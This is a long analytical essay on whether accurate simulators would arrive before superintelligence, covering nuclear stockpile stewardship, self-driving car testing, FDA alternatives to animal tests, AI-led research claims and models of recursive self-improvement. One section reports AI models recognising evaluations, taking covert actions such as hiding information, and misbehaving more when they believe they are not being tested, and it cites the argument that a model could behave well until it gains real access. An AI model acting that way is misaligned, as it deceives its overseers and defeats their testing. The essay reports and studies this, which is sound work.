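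A group at the University of Copenhagen disputes even that. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had worked on the system for four years without publishing, had shared its research with Claude, and believes the new finding matches its own. Anthropic has denied drawing on the group's work. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished his doctorate at the university, told CNN that he had put drafts of his dissertation into his private Claude account. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says he cannot show that Anthropic took the work. He thinks it more likely that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests.

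If Claude found the pattern independently, it did quickly what might take an expert weeks or months. Comparing that with Copenhagen's four years would still be misleading, because the group may have spent much of that time on other questions. If Claude had help from the group's work, the case is much weaker evidence of what an AI can get out of old records. Either way, nobody yet knows what the system does. Human scientists did all of Anthropic's laboratory work, and the next step is more laboratory work. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that getting from an "interesting pattern" to "useful knowledge" is most of the work.

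### Could an AI build nanomachines at the first attempt?

In the nanotechnology dispute, the AI would have to do more than in any of these examples, because it would be designing a working machine of a kind nobody has ever made. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*, a forum post replying to Yudkowsky, argues that this would take years of work in good laboratories. According to the post, an experienced engineer can often design a circuit board that works the first time, but only because other people have already studied every chip on it, and nanomachines have no such well-understood parts. It adds that the AI could not hide the necessary experiments among unrelated ones, because it would need data about nanomachines in particular.

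Chemists who share this view contrast the problem with AlphaFold's, where hundreds of thousands of measured protein structures are available for training a program and checking its answers. No comparable collection exists for the reactions that would assemble a diamond-like machine atom by atom. An AI could train a fast program on quantum calculations instead, but the calculations fast enough for this can have errors larger than the energy differences that decide how a reaction goes. The AI would need experiments to find out which of its approximations had failed.

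A reply to the post, apparently by Yudkowsky, compares this argument with the old doubts about protein folding. In 2008 he claimed only that a superintelligence could predict how specially chosen proteins fold, but AlphaFold later predicted the folding of natural ones. He thinks a superintelligence could also choose easily predicted proteins for building its nanomachines. Another commenter adds that only the basic parts need detailed simulation. For example, engineers simulate the electrons in a transistor but treat the transistor as a simple component when they design a circuit.

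AlphaFold is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what no AI could predict. It is weaker evidence that an AI could do without experiments, because it succeeded where people had already done an enormous number of them. Protein designers choose predictable structures, and most of their binders are bundles of simple coils. Yet only about a quarter of Claude's designs worked, even though they just had to bind to a target.

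Suppose a first nanofactory needs ten different designed proteins, each with a 27 per cent chance of working. The chance that all ten work is about two in a million. For an even chance, each protein would need to have a 93 per cent chance of working. The designer could instead put ten versions of each protein in the beaker, which would raise the chance of having at least one working version of each to 64 per cent. That assumes the faulty versions don't interfere and that versions fail independently, which the 90 failures against maltose-binding protein make doubtful. A superintelligence might have a much higher success rate than Claude, but nobody can estimate it from these results.

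Yudkowsky's scenario begins with proteins, for which there are good records, then moves to diamond-like machines, for which there are almost none. A commenter on the post suggests that the design could include some experimentation. If the first protein machines could test the next ones, trial and error would continue without depending on people in a laboratory. This would make the second stage much faster, provided the first stage worked.

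The post lists developments that could shorten the delay, including factories that can make new products with little retooling, robots that can do laboratory work, and more human research on nanomachines. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that robots aren't close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

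## Fields that replaced part of their real-world testing

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in 1992, yet its weapons laboratories still report every year on whether the weapons would work. Because the law barred the most direct test, the laboratories had to rely on simulation for much of the missing evidence. Developers of self-driving cars and medicines later replaced a smaller part of their real-world testing with simulation. In all three fields, the reliability of the results depends heavily on how far people use the simulator beyond the real data it was built on.

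### Nuclear weapons without nuclear explosions

The United States carried out 1,054 explosive nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, by its own count (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, 2025). Congress then passed a moratorium, and successive presidents continued it. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, has since relied on a programme called stockpile stewardship.

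In a modern weapon, chemical explosives crush a hollow shell of plutonium, called a pit, and start a chain reaction. The heat fuses deuterium and tritium gas inside the shell, releasing neutrons that strengthen the reaction. This first stage, the primary, sets off a larger second stage. Simulators calculate the whole sequence. NNSA's head told Congress in his April 2026 *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* that El Capitan, the agency's largest computer for this purpose, has a peak speed of 1.8 quintillion calculations per second.

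The laboratories can check their programs against the old tests, but this check is weaker than it sounds, because designers in the testing era often adjusted numbers in their programs until the output matched a test. Oreskes and colleagues distrusted the same habit in groundwater models. *Nuclear Weapons*, a 2006 report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, also notes that only a few of the tests were designed to collect data on the uncertainties in a particular part of the nuclear package. Some of those parts can't be tested without a nuclear explosion, so scientists have to extrapolate from other phenomena.

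New experiments provide data on separate parts of the problem. In a subcritical experiment, chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States had done 34 of these by May 2024, and NNSA wants to do three a year by the end of the decade. At the National Ignition Facility in California, lasers squeeze a pellet of fusion fuel to the temperatures and pressures found in an exploding weapon. Its record shot, in April 2025, used 2.08 megajoules of laser energy and released 8.6 megajoules, about as much as two kilograms of TNT. A 100-kiloton warhead releases about 50 million times more. The shots can test the physics of burning fusion fuel, but no laboratory experiment combines all the stages at full scale.

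### Comparing margins with uncertainties

Since 2001, the laboratories have organised this evidence with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. It starts from the conditions a weapon must meet at each stage for the next stage to work, which JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, calls performance "gates". The margin *M* is the gap between the value the simulator predicts and the lowest value that would be enough. *U* is the combined uncertainty in both numbers. Designers want *M*/*U* comfortably above 1.

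The real values are secret, but suppose a primary has to release 5 units of energy to set off the second stage, and the simulator predicts 8. The margin *M* is 3, and if the uncertainty *U* is 1.5, the ratio *M*/*U* is 2. If thirty years of ageing lower the prediction to 7.5 and raise *U* to 2, the ratio falls to 1.25. Physicists could try to reduce *U* with more experiments, or engineers could increase *M*, for example by replacing the tritium more often so that the primary releases more energy.

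The chance of failure at a ratio of 2 depends on what *U* represents. The primary has about a 2.3 per cent chance of falling short if *U* is one standard deviation of a bell curve, and no chance if *U* is the largest error anyone considers possible. The National Academies reviewed the method and judged it "sound and valuable", but found that the laboratories had not finished identifying the gates and their margins, and that the method relied on expert judgement. If a gate were missing from the list, as the sloshing fuel was from the rocket simulator, healthy ratios at all the other gates would not reveal it.

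*Is Nuclear Testing Needed?*, by Goodman and Mallin, reports that the laboratory directors have completed their annual assessment every year since 1996, most recently on 22 September 2025. In 2024 the head of NNSA said there was no technical reason to resume testing. These people know the weapons well, but nobody has checked their judgements against a nuclear explosion. Thirty years without a known failure is therefore weak evidence of the simulators' accuracy.

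During an earlier pause in US and Soviet testing, from 1958 to 1961, American designers changed the chemical explosive in the W52 warhead without a nuclear test. When they tested it in 1963, it released far less energy than they had predicted. Their computers were much less powerful than modern ones, so the failure is better evidence that small changes can be dangerous than that simulations on El Capitan would be wrong.

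Simulations of the present stockpile stay fairly close to the test data, because the weapons are based on designs that were exploded in nuclear tests in Nevada. The main extrapolation is to older plutonium, which damages itself as it decays. Nobody has exploded a pit as old as those in today's weapons will eventually be. To study this aging, scientists have added plutonium-238, which decays much faster, to samples of the metal, so that a few years in the laboratory cause as much damage as several decades of normal aging.

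### New warheads and the order to resume testing

Simulating a new warhead design means going further beyond the data from past tests. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts worry new warheads could "result in demands to resume explosive testing". The National Academies were more optimistic, concluding that the margins method could help certify new designs without a nuclear test. They considered a proposed replacement warhead. Its designers had started from tested designs and increased the energy of the primary, which left more margin for setting off the second stage. In effect, the designers chose a weapon that was easy to simulate. Even so, JASON reported in 2007 that certification was not yet assured, and Congress stopped funding the warhead before anyone built it.

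NNSA now has more ambitious plans. Williams told Congress that it intends to demonstrate "novel systems" within two years and deliver a usable weapon within another two. *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang, 2026) describes an internal memo from February 2026 that calls for at least two such systems by the end of 2028. The case for certifying them by simulation depends largely on how closely they resemble anything the United States has tested, which the public can't judge.

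President Trump ordered a return to nuclear testing on 30 October 2025, saying that other countries were testing. No reported failure of simulation preceded the order. Three days later, his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests under discussion were "system tests" without nuclear explosions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (2025). Other officials have since left open the possibility of explosive tests. In February 2026 a senior State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said the country was ready for low-yield tests, according to AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026). In March one of his superiors told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities,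 no nuclear testing line item* (2026) reports that NNSA's 2027 budget request contains no line for nuclear testing. In August Yeaw was still defending preparations to resume testing, citing suspected secret Chinese tests, according to Salem's *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (2026). Under current policy, an explosive test would take two to three years to prepare.

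Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, opposes restarting nuclear tests. The United States has done far more of them than Russia or China and has better computers, so he thinks a new round would mainly help the other two catch up. In his view, the American simulators are good partly because of data from a thousand real explosions, and a country without that data could not get the same confidence from software alone.

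### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Self-driving cars can be tested on roads, but human drivers cause so few deaths per mile that a fleet must drive a very long way before an absence of deaths is good evidence of safety. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distance in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND.

Let *F* be the chance of a death in any one mile. If miles are independent, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. Suppose a car is exactly as deadly as human drivers. To claim with confidence *C* that it is at least as safe as they are, its developer needs a record so long that such a car would have had only a 1 − *C* chance of achieving it by luck. Setting (1 − *F*)ⁿ = 1 − *C* and taking logarithms gives

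*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *F*).

For very small *F*, ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F*, so

*n* ≈ −ln(1 − *C*) / *F*.

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the death rate per mile, *F*, is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher, autonomous cars would have to drive *n* = −ln(0.05)/*F*, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

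That requirement assumes no deaths. A single death raises it to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the formula requires only 3.9 million injury-free miles, which the fleet could drive in about two months.

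The calculation assumes that nothing is known about the car's safety at the start. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody would put such a car on the road. Developers already have evidence from simulation, test tracks and design reviews. Suppose that evidence justifies a 90 per cent probability that the car has a tenth of the human death rate, and a 10 per cent probability that it has twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, Bayes' rule raises the 90 per cent to nearly 99. On the road record alone, Kalra and Paddock's formula would give only 66 per cent confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers. Simulation can therefore greatly reduce the driving needed, if the initial 90 per cent was justified.

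The same contributor points out that the simple calculation assumes nothing changes. Developers update their software all the time, so miles driven by last year's version are only indirect evidence about this year's.

### Waymo's billions of simulated miles

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation by 2021, according to Lee's essay in Understanding AI. When it announced a new simulator, Waymo (2026) put its real mileage at nearly 200 million and its simulated mileage only at "billions". The newer real figure covers only driving without a human at the wheel, so the two are not fully comparable. But Waymo has plainly used simulation to prepare for a huge expansion of real driving rather than to drive less.

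At the 2013 human death rate, 200 million miles of driving would result in about two deaths, so even a record with no deaths over that distance would not meet Kalra and Paddock's standard. The actual record is also not free of deaths by their measure, because the human rate includes deaths regardless of blame. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo car, and a person in another car died.

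The simplest kind of driving simulation replays sensor recordings from a real trip with new software in control. Once the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, the recording no longer matches the car's position. The simulator then has to work out what the cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) would have detected from the new position, and predict how the driver behind would have reacted.

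To check such predictions, Waymo compares simulated road users with recorded ones. In a public contest it has run since 2023, programs receive about one second of real traffic and produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The contest tests for statistical correctness rather than exact prediction, so a program scores well if the speeds, distances and collisions in the real recording were likely according to its 32 versions.

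In 2021, Waymo researchers also reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from the area around Chandler, Arizona, and put a simulated Waymo car in place of the vehicles involved. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the car that had caused it, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other car. The simulated traffic was based on real events, but crashes caused by people can't include new kinds of crash that only a computer would cause.

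In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator meant to go beyond the company's own records. It is adapted from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, and generates both camera images and lidar data. It can start from a real event and change what happens, for example to test how the car would avoid a vehicle coming the wrong way. It can also create scenes such as an encounter with an elephant. Waymo says that Genie's training on a very large collection of videos lets it explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet", according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*.

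Waymo has no recordings of its own from those situations to compare with the simulation's output. A simulated elephant may still be useful for practice, since a car that stops for many strange obstacles will probably stop for a real elephant. But it would be poor evidence of how often the car hits elephants, or of anything else that depends on how the animal moves.

Self-driving cars have had trouble with ordinary situations on the road. Lee mentions directions from police officers and firefighters, which are hard to simulate because the simulator would need to predict the officer's next action. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. Some of these incidents came after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them, and in December it issued a recall. School buses can be simulated, but Waymo's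 tests evidently failed to show how its cars would behave around real ones, both before the first incidents and after the first repair.

A power cut in San Francisco that December revealed a different sort of problem. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and they passed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes sent a request to a human helper to confirm its decision. Because lights were out across much of the city, so many cars did this at once that the requests piled up, and cars blocked junctions while they waited. A simulation of one car at one dark junction would have missed this fault. To find it, someone would have had to think of simulating the whole fleet together with its helpers.

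### Medicines and the animals that stand in for people

In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration published its *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*. It proposes gradually replacing animal studies of drug safety with computer models, tests on human cells and "organs on chips", small devices in which living cells imitate part of an organ. According to The Scientist's *Is This the End of Animal Testing?*, the agency wants animal studies to be the exception within three to five years.

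An animal is a model of a human patient, and sometimes a bad one. In 2006 six volunteers in London took an antibody called TGN1412 at a dose 500 times smaller than one monkeys had tolerated, and all six suffered organ failure. A computer model can therefore replace a monkey if it predicts the effect on people at least as well as the monkey does, even if it isn't perfect. The FDA has started this replacement with antibodies, whose effects on people are often hard to predict from animal tests.

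The first reductions in animal testing have come mostly from dropping tests that added little. Two changes described in the FDA's progress report, *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), do not require a simulator of the human body. One is the end of unnecessary six-month primate studies for some antibodies. The other is wider use of a review of all existing evidence, which can replace cancer studies that need more than 1,000 animals per product.

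Regulators had accepted computer predictions for narrower questions long before the roadmap. If a medicine contains traces of an unwanted chemical, international guidelines let the manufacturer use two kinds of program to predict whether the chemical damages DNA. One applies rules written by experts, and the other finds statistical patterns in past results. If both predict no damage, the manufacturer can usually skip the standard test on bacteria. The programs are based on laboratory results for thousands of chemicals, and their predictions don't count for an impurity unlike any of them.

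Simulations also help set doses for patients who take two drugs at once. The makers of ibrutinib, a cancer drug, gave volunteers ibrutinib with a medicine that strongly blocks the enzyme that breaks ibrutinib down, and measured how much more of the drug stayed in their blood. They then used a model of the body's organs and enzymes to predict the effect of weaker blockers, and the FDA accepted the simulated results for the drug's label. The weaker blockers lay between two measured cases, the strong blocker and no blocker, so the model only had to interpolate.

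In 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes in place of animal tests for programs that control insulin pumps. The simulator contains 300 virtual patients, whose responses to meals and insulin are based on measurements of real people. A developer can find out in an afternoon whether a program would give a virtual child a dangerous overdose. If the program passes, the developer still has to test it on human volunteers, because the simulator may not capture the effects of exercise, illness or a badly fitted pump.

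In its 2025 draft guidance on AI models, the FDA applies the standard of adequate simulation by basing the evidence a model needs on how much the model will influence a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. A model that helps doctors choose which patients to watch more closely needs less evidence than one used alone to decide who can go home unmonitored.

The roadmap covers the studies that companies do before human trials, as Gibson Dunn's *FDA's Roadmap to Reducing Preclinical Animal Safety Studies* explains, and doesn't propose to replace the trials themselves. American law requires well-controlled clinical studies to show that a drug works. Even without that law, someone would have to run them, because when a drug acts in a new way, no records exist of what happens to people who take it for a year. The FDA also depends on human data to judge the substitutes for animal tests.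 According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the agency plans to compare the substitutes with safety records from countries where people have already taken the drugs.

### AI systems that can recognise a test

AI companies test their models in simulated workplaces, with invented emails, files and colleagues, to see whether a model will deceive its users or break rules. Unlike a fuel tank, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. In 2025 researchers showed models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as the more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. That September, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that special training had cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, from 13 per cent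 to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, models misbehaved less if they believed they were being tested and more if they didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. Later that month, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests.

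More realistic tests should help, and companies can build them from records of real use. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that such tests won't fool a superintelligence. If it made a clever trade on the stock market, the testers would have to fake a billion intelligent human trades in response. Nobody has built such a system, but a milder version of the argument already applies. Developers most want to know what a model would do with access to real money, weapons or power stations, and they have few records of such use to build tests from. A model that detects the simulation can behave well until it has real access.

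## Whether accurate simulators would come before or after superintelligence

People built the simulators that have replaced some tests of warheads, cars and medicines without help from a superintelligence. If "perfect" means adequate for one of those jobs, the third premise is already false. The premise is still unsettled for simulators that nobody has built, such as one accurate enough to design a new kind of machine without prototypes. Nobody can confidently predict when either that simulator or superintelligence will arrive, so much of the dispute is about which would be needed to build the other.

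### Four views of the order

A commenter on Lee's essay at Understanding AI thought that only an AGI could build a good world simulator. That is circular, because the AGI would itself need a simulator to train in. The same commenter wondered whether one language model could describe an imaginary world while another acted in it, like a player in a role-playing game, to rehearse its plans and think through the consequences. A later commenter, apparently the same person, doubted that the second model could learn more about the real world than the first model knew. If the first model had read many novels, it might also make events unfold as they do in fiction.

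People have gotten around this circular dependency in small steps. For example, the team that built the racing drone Swift corrected a rough simulator with data from fifty seconds of real flight. Neither the drone nor the simulator had to be very good at the start.

A commenter on Sokolsky's post thought in 2022 that by the time AGI arrives, people will already have fully automated factories and nearly perfect simulations of physics. The commenter gave no reasons for expecting the simulations. Language models have since improved much faster than programs that simulate air flow or chemistry, so simulators now look less likely to come first. Lee's more modest expectation, that human engineers would build useful simulators with the help of narrow AI, has held up better.

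Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that superintelligence will depend on using AI throughout the real economy, and that no simulator can replace this. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but argues that models become good at what they can practise, and that for most tasks AI companies have only descriptions of the work, not records of people doing it. Programmers have left an enormous amount of code, but there is no comparable record of people negotiating deals, so even a model that learned more from each example would lack examples to learn from. A model that has read people's advice about the card game Dominion can write convincing advice of its own and still play the game badly.

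Reed also doubts that simulated practice could fill the gap. An AI shut inside a datacentre could raise its scores on simulated tasks without knowing whether it was getting better at the real ones. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Reed's more speculative argument, drawn from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that much of the information in a market does not exist until people trade, because customers reveal what they want by choosing. Even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator could not produce that information beforehand.

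Hayek's point is a good reason to doubt simulations of elections or new products, where outcomes depend on people's preferences, but it has little bearing on physical objects such as fuel tanks. For machines, Reed's argument depends on simulated practice being hard to check, a problem robotics researchers have sometimes overcome with a few real trials. Reed warns that the essay makes "bombastic claims" and that its claim about missing data is partly a guess. If Reed is right, much real testing will come before superintelligence, whether or not anyone builds a better simulator.

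Yudkowsky and Soares take a different view in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They concede that minds thinking a thousand times faster than ours would not produce technology a thousand times faster, because they would have to wait for experiments. But they argue that a clever enough thinker can reduce the waiting. It might find the answer in old observations, or combine several experiments into one and untangle the results. It might order a single bacterium with the genes to make many drugs, instead of ordering each drug separately.

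The thinker might also replace one slow, reliable test with several quick, unreliable ones. Suppose a quick test is right 80 per cent of the time. If seven run side by side and their errors are independent, the majority will be right nearly 97 per cent of the time. Running more tests won't correct for a flaw they all share.

Einstein's general relativity is the supplement's main example of learning from old data. Astronomers confirmed its prediction of how the sun's gravity bends starlight during the solar eclipse of 1919, but the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's did not. A careful thinker could therefore have accepted it before the eclipse. The supplement gives the gap between theory and confirmation as eight years, but Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, less than four years before the eclipse. The example shows how much one person could learn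 from existing records. But Mercury moves through nearly empty space under a law with hardly any adjustable constants, while the behaviour of a new machine depends on many details of its materials and surroundings that old records may not contain.

The supplement's practical examples are less impressive. The Human Genome Project finished two years early, which cut a fifteen-year plan by 13 per cent. Engineers take great care to get a space probe right before launch because they can't easily fix it afterwards, but they also test it on the ground by shaking it and by heating and chilling it in a vacuum chamber. They replace expensive tests partly with thought and partly with cheaper tests.

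A commenter on Sokolsky's post argued that people cannot develop large programs without a lot of trial and error, even though almost every failure looks avoidable afterwards to someone clever enough. The clues to a failure may have been there beforehand, but so were many that led nowhere. A superintelligence would be better at telling the useful clues from the others, but nobody knows how much better.

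### What a superintelligence has to be good at

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* discusses how quickly robots would improve after AI became very powerful. It argues that even with entirely realistic simulations and the best possible learning method, today's robots could not do everything people can. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, whereas one robot hand has 94 sensors. An average man can lift 20 kilograms with each hand, but the Shadow hand, a well-known research model, can carry only four. Better hands will need new materials and motors, and someone will have to test whether they survive a month of heavy use. The essay predicts that AI will reduce the number of prototypes needed but not eliminate them.

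In the comments, one reader objected that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours. The reader argued that an AI that could not do this substantially better would not be the product of a true intelligence explosion. Another commenter defined superintelligence more narrowly, as a system better than people at creating better superintelligences, and said it would still need people to move things around, build factories and do research on robots, at least at first. The two disagree about robots partly because they mean different things by superintelligence.

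On the broader definition, a superintelligence must already be good at physical engineering. If Reed is right that skill requires practice, the superintelligence must have practised on real machines or in accurate simulators. If it used simulators, they came before superintelligence and the third premise is false. If it used real machines, the premise may be true, but much of the testing that people wanted the simulator to replace has already happened.

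On the narrower definition, a system that far surpassed people at mathematics, programming and AI research would count as superintelligent even if it had never designed a working physical device. Such a system could arrive without an accurate simulator of anything physical. The third premise is then a plausible forecast, and the wait for the simulator depends partly on how soon such a system arrives.

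### Where the computer test is the real test

Mathematics and programming don't have the sim-to-real gap that robotics has because, as Lee said of chess, success inside the computer is real success. A program can check every step of a formal proof, and no measurement of the outside world could prove it wrong. A programmer who wants to know if some code sorts a list correctly can run the code itself rather than a model of it.

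Much AI research can be tested entirely inside a computer. A researcher with an idea for a better training method can train a network with it and measure the result. Inference Magazine points out that people can test an automated AI researcher this way too, but to test an automated robotics researcher they need results from real robots, which are expensive to collect.

The exception has limits, because code can pass its tests and still be unsuitable for use. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of problems from the maintainers' own projects. AI researchers also face a version of the simulator problem. The largest training runs take too much time and computing to repeat for every idea, so researchers try ideas on small networks first, and a method that helps a small network may not help a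 large one.

### How fast the digital fields are moving

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's "time horizon". This is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks, mostly in software, that the model completes in half its attempts. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, put the recent rate at about tenfold a year. The post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, as companies became less able to raise the share of their computing used for reinforcement learning.

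The measurements have become less reliable as the models have improved. When the longest horizon was 12 hours, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* warned that this was close to the most METR's tasks could measure. METR later estimated one model's horizon at 16 hours or more, but said its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

Anthropic tries to measure how much of its own AI research its model Claude performs. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, full autonomy would mean finding a problem, deciding what to do about it, and developing, testing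 and deploying a solution without human involvement. Anthropic compiled the figures itself from internal records, including Slack messages, and they don't measure how much faster the work gets done.

In an 11-week study at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, METR examined how fast the company's models were improving. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that the models' scores on a combined set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that help from AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

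Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times.

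The benchmarks also favour tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR's result is therefore good evidence of faster progress on tasks that can be fully tested on a computer, but weak evidence about anything else.

### Whether AI research will feed on itself

If better AI speeds up AI research, which produces still better AI, progress could accelerate without any more people or computers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong this feedback has to be for that to happen. They let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI algorithms, which is higher when a developer needs less computing to train a model of a given ability. They then ask how a 1 per cent rise in *A* changes the pace of new improvements.

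A rise in *A* has a direct effect, because earlier discoveries can make later ones easier or harder. It also has an indirect effect. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

(direct elasticity) + (elasticity of AI ability to *A*) × (elasticity of the pace of improvement to AI ability) > 1.

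Suppose the direct elasticity is 0.4 and the two others are 0.5 and 0.8. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.8. A 10 per cent rise in *A* speeds up new improvements by about 8 per cent, so the percentage growth rate falls. If the last elasticity were 1.4 instead, the total would be 1.1 and the growth rate would increase.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the condition holds if each extra point on a general index of AI ability makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9 per cent since companies began using AI agents to write code. Over ten points, that makes research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about four times at 15 per cent. They think the actual figure has been rising lately. In a METR research note (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid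 acceleration.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because the more agents work on a problem, the more they repeat one another. Shortages of data or of computing power for experiments could also weaken the feedback.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow and broad abilities. AI could improve very quickly at finding better algorithms without improving much at other valuable work. The result would be a narrow superintelligence, which could arrive before accurate simulators of the physical world.

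Davidson, Halperin and colleagues are more optimistic about other fields in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. Research in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough. In physical research, whether it can spread that fast depends largely on how much real testing AI can do without.

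### The speed-up formula

Suppose a share *s* of a project's time goes on physical steps that AI can't shorten, and AI does everything else *k* times as fast. If the project used to take one year, the physical steps still take *s* years and the rest takes (1 − *s*)/*k* years. The whole project is therefore faster by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates it with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour. With *s* = 1/3 and *k* = 10, the formula gives a speedup of 2.5, so the trip takes 1.2 hours. Even instant travel would make the trip only three times as fast.

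The table applies the formula to research projects.

| Share of time on physical steps | Other work 10 times as fast | Other work 1,000 times as fast | Other work instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 10 per cent | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 per cent | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Once thinking is fast, speeding it up further saves very little time, but an imperfect simulator can still save a great deal. Suppose real tests take up half of a project's time. If AI does the rest 1,000 times as fast, the project is only about twice as fast. If a simulator also removes nine tests out of ten, the project becomes nearly 20 times as fast. The third premise leaves out this possibility. An AI well below superintelligence could help build that simulator, and physical progress would then speed up a further tenfold, even though every project would still need real tests.

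Digital work can have slow steps too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude writes code so quickly at Anthropic that human review has become the constraint, which the company describes as an example of Amdahl's law. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the company's AI agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for people. With *s* = 0.8, even an infinitely fast agent would finish a session only 1.25 times as fast. Waiting may slow the company as a whole less than this suggests, because one employee can supervise several agents at once.

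The same effect may explain a gap in METR's findings. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but its models were improving only about twice as fast as before. If both figures were correct and comparable, *s* would be nearly one half under the formula. Infobae notes that METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, so the true *s* could be quite different.

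### A century of progress in a decade

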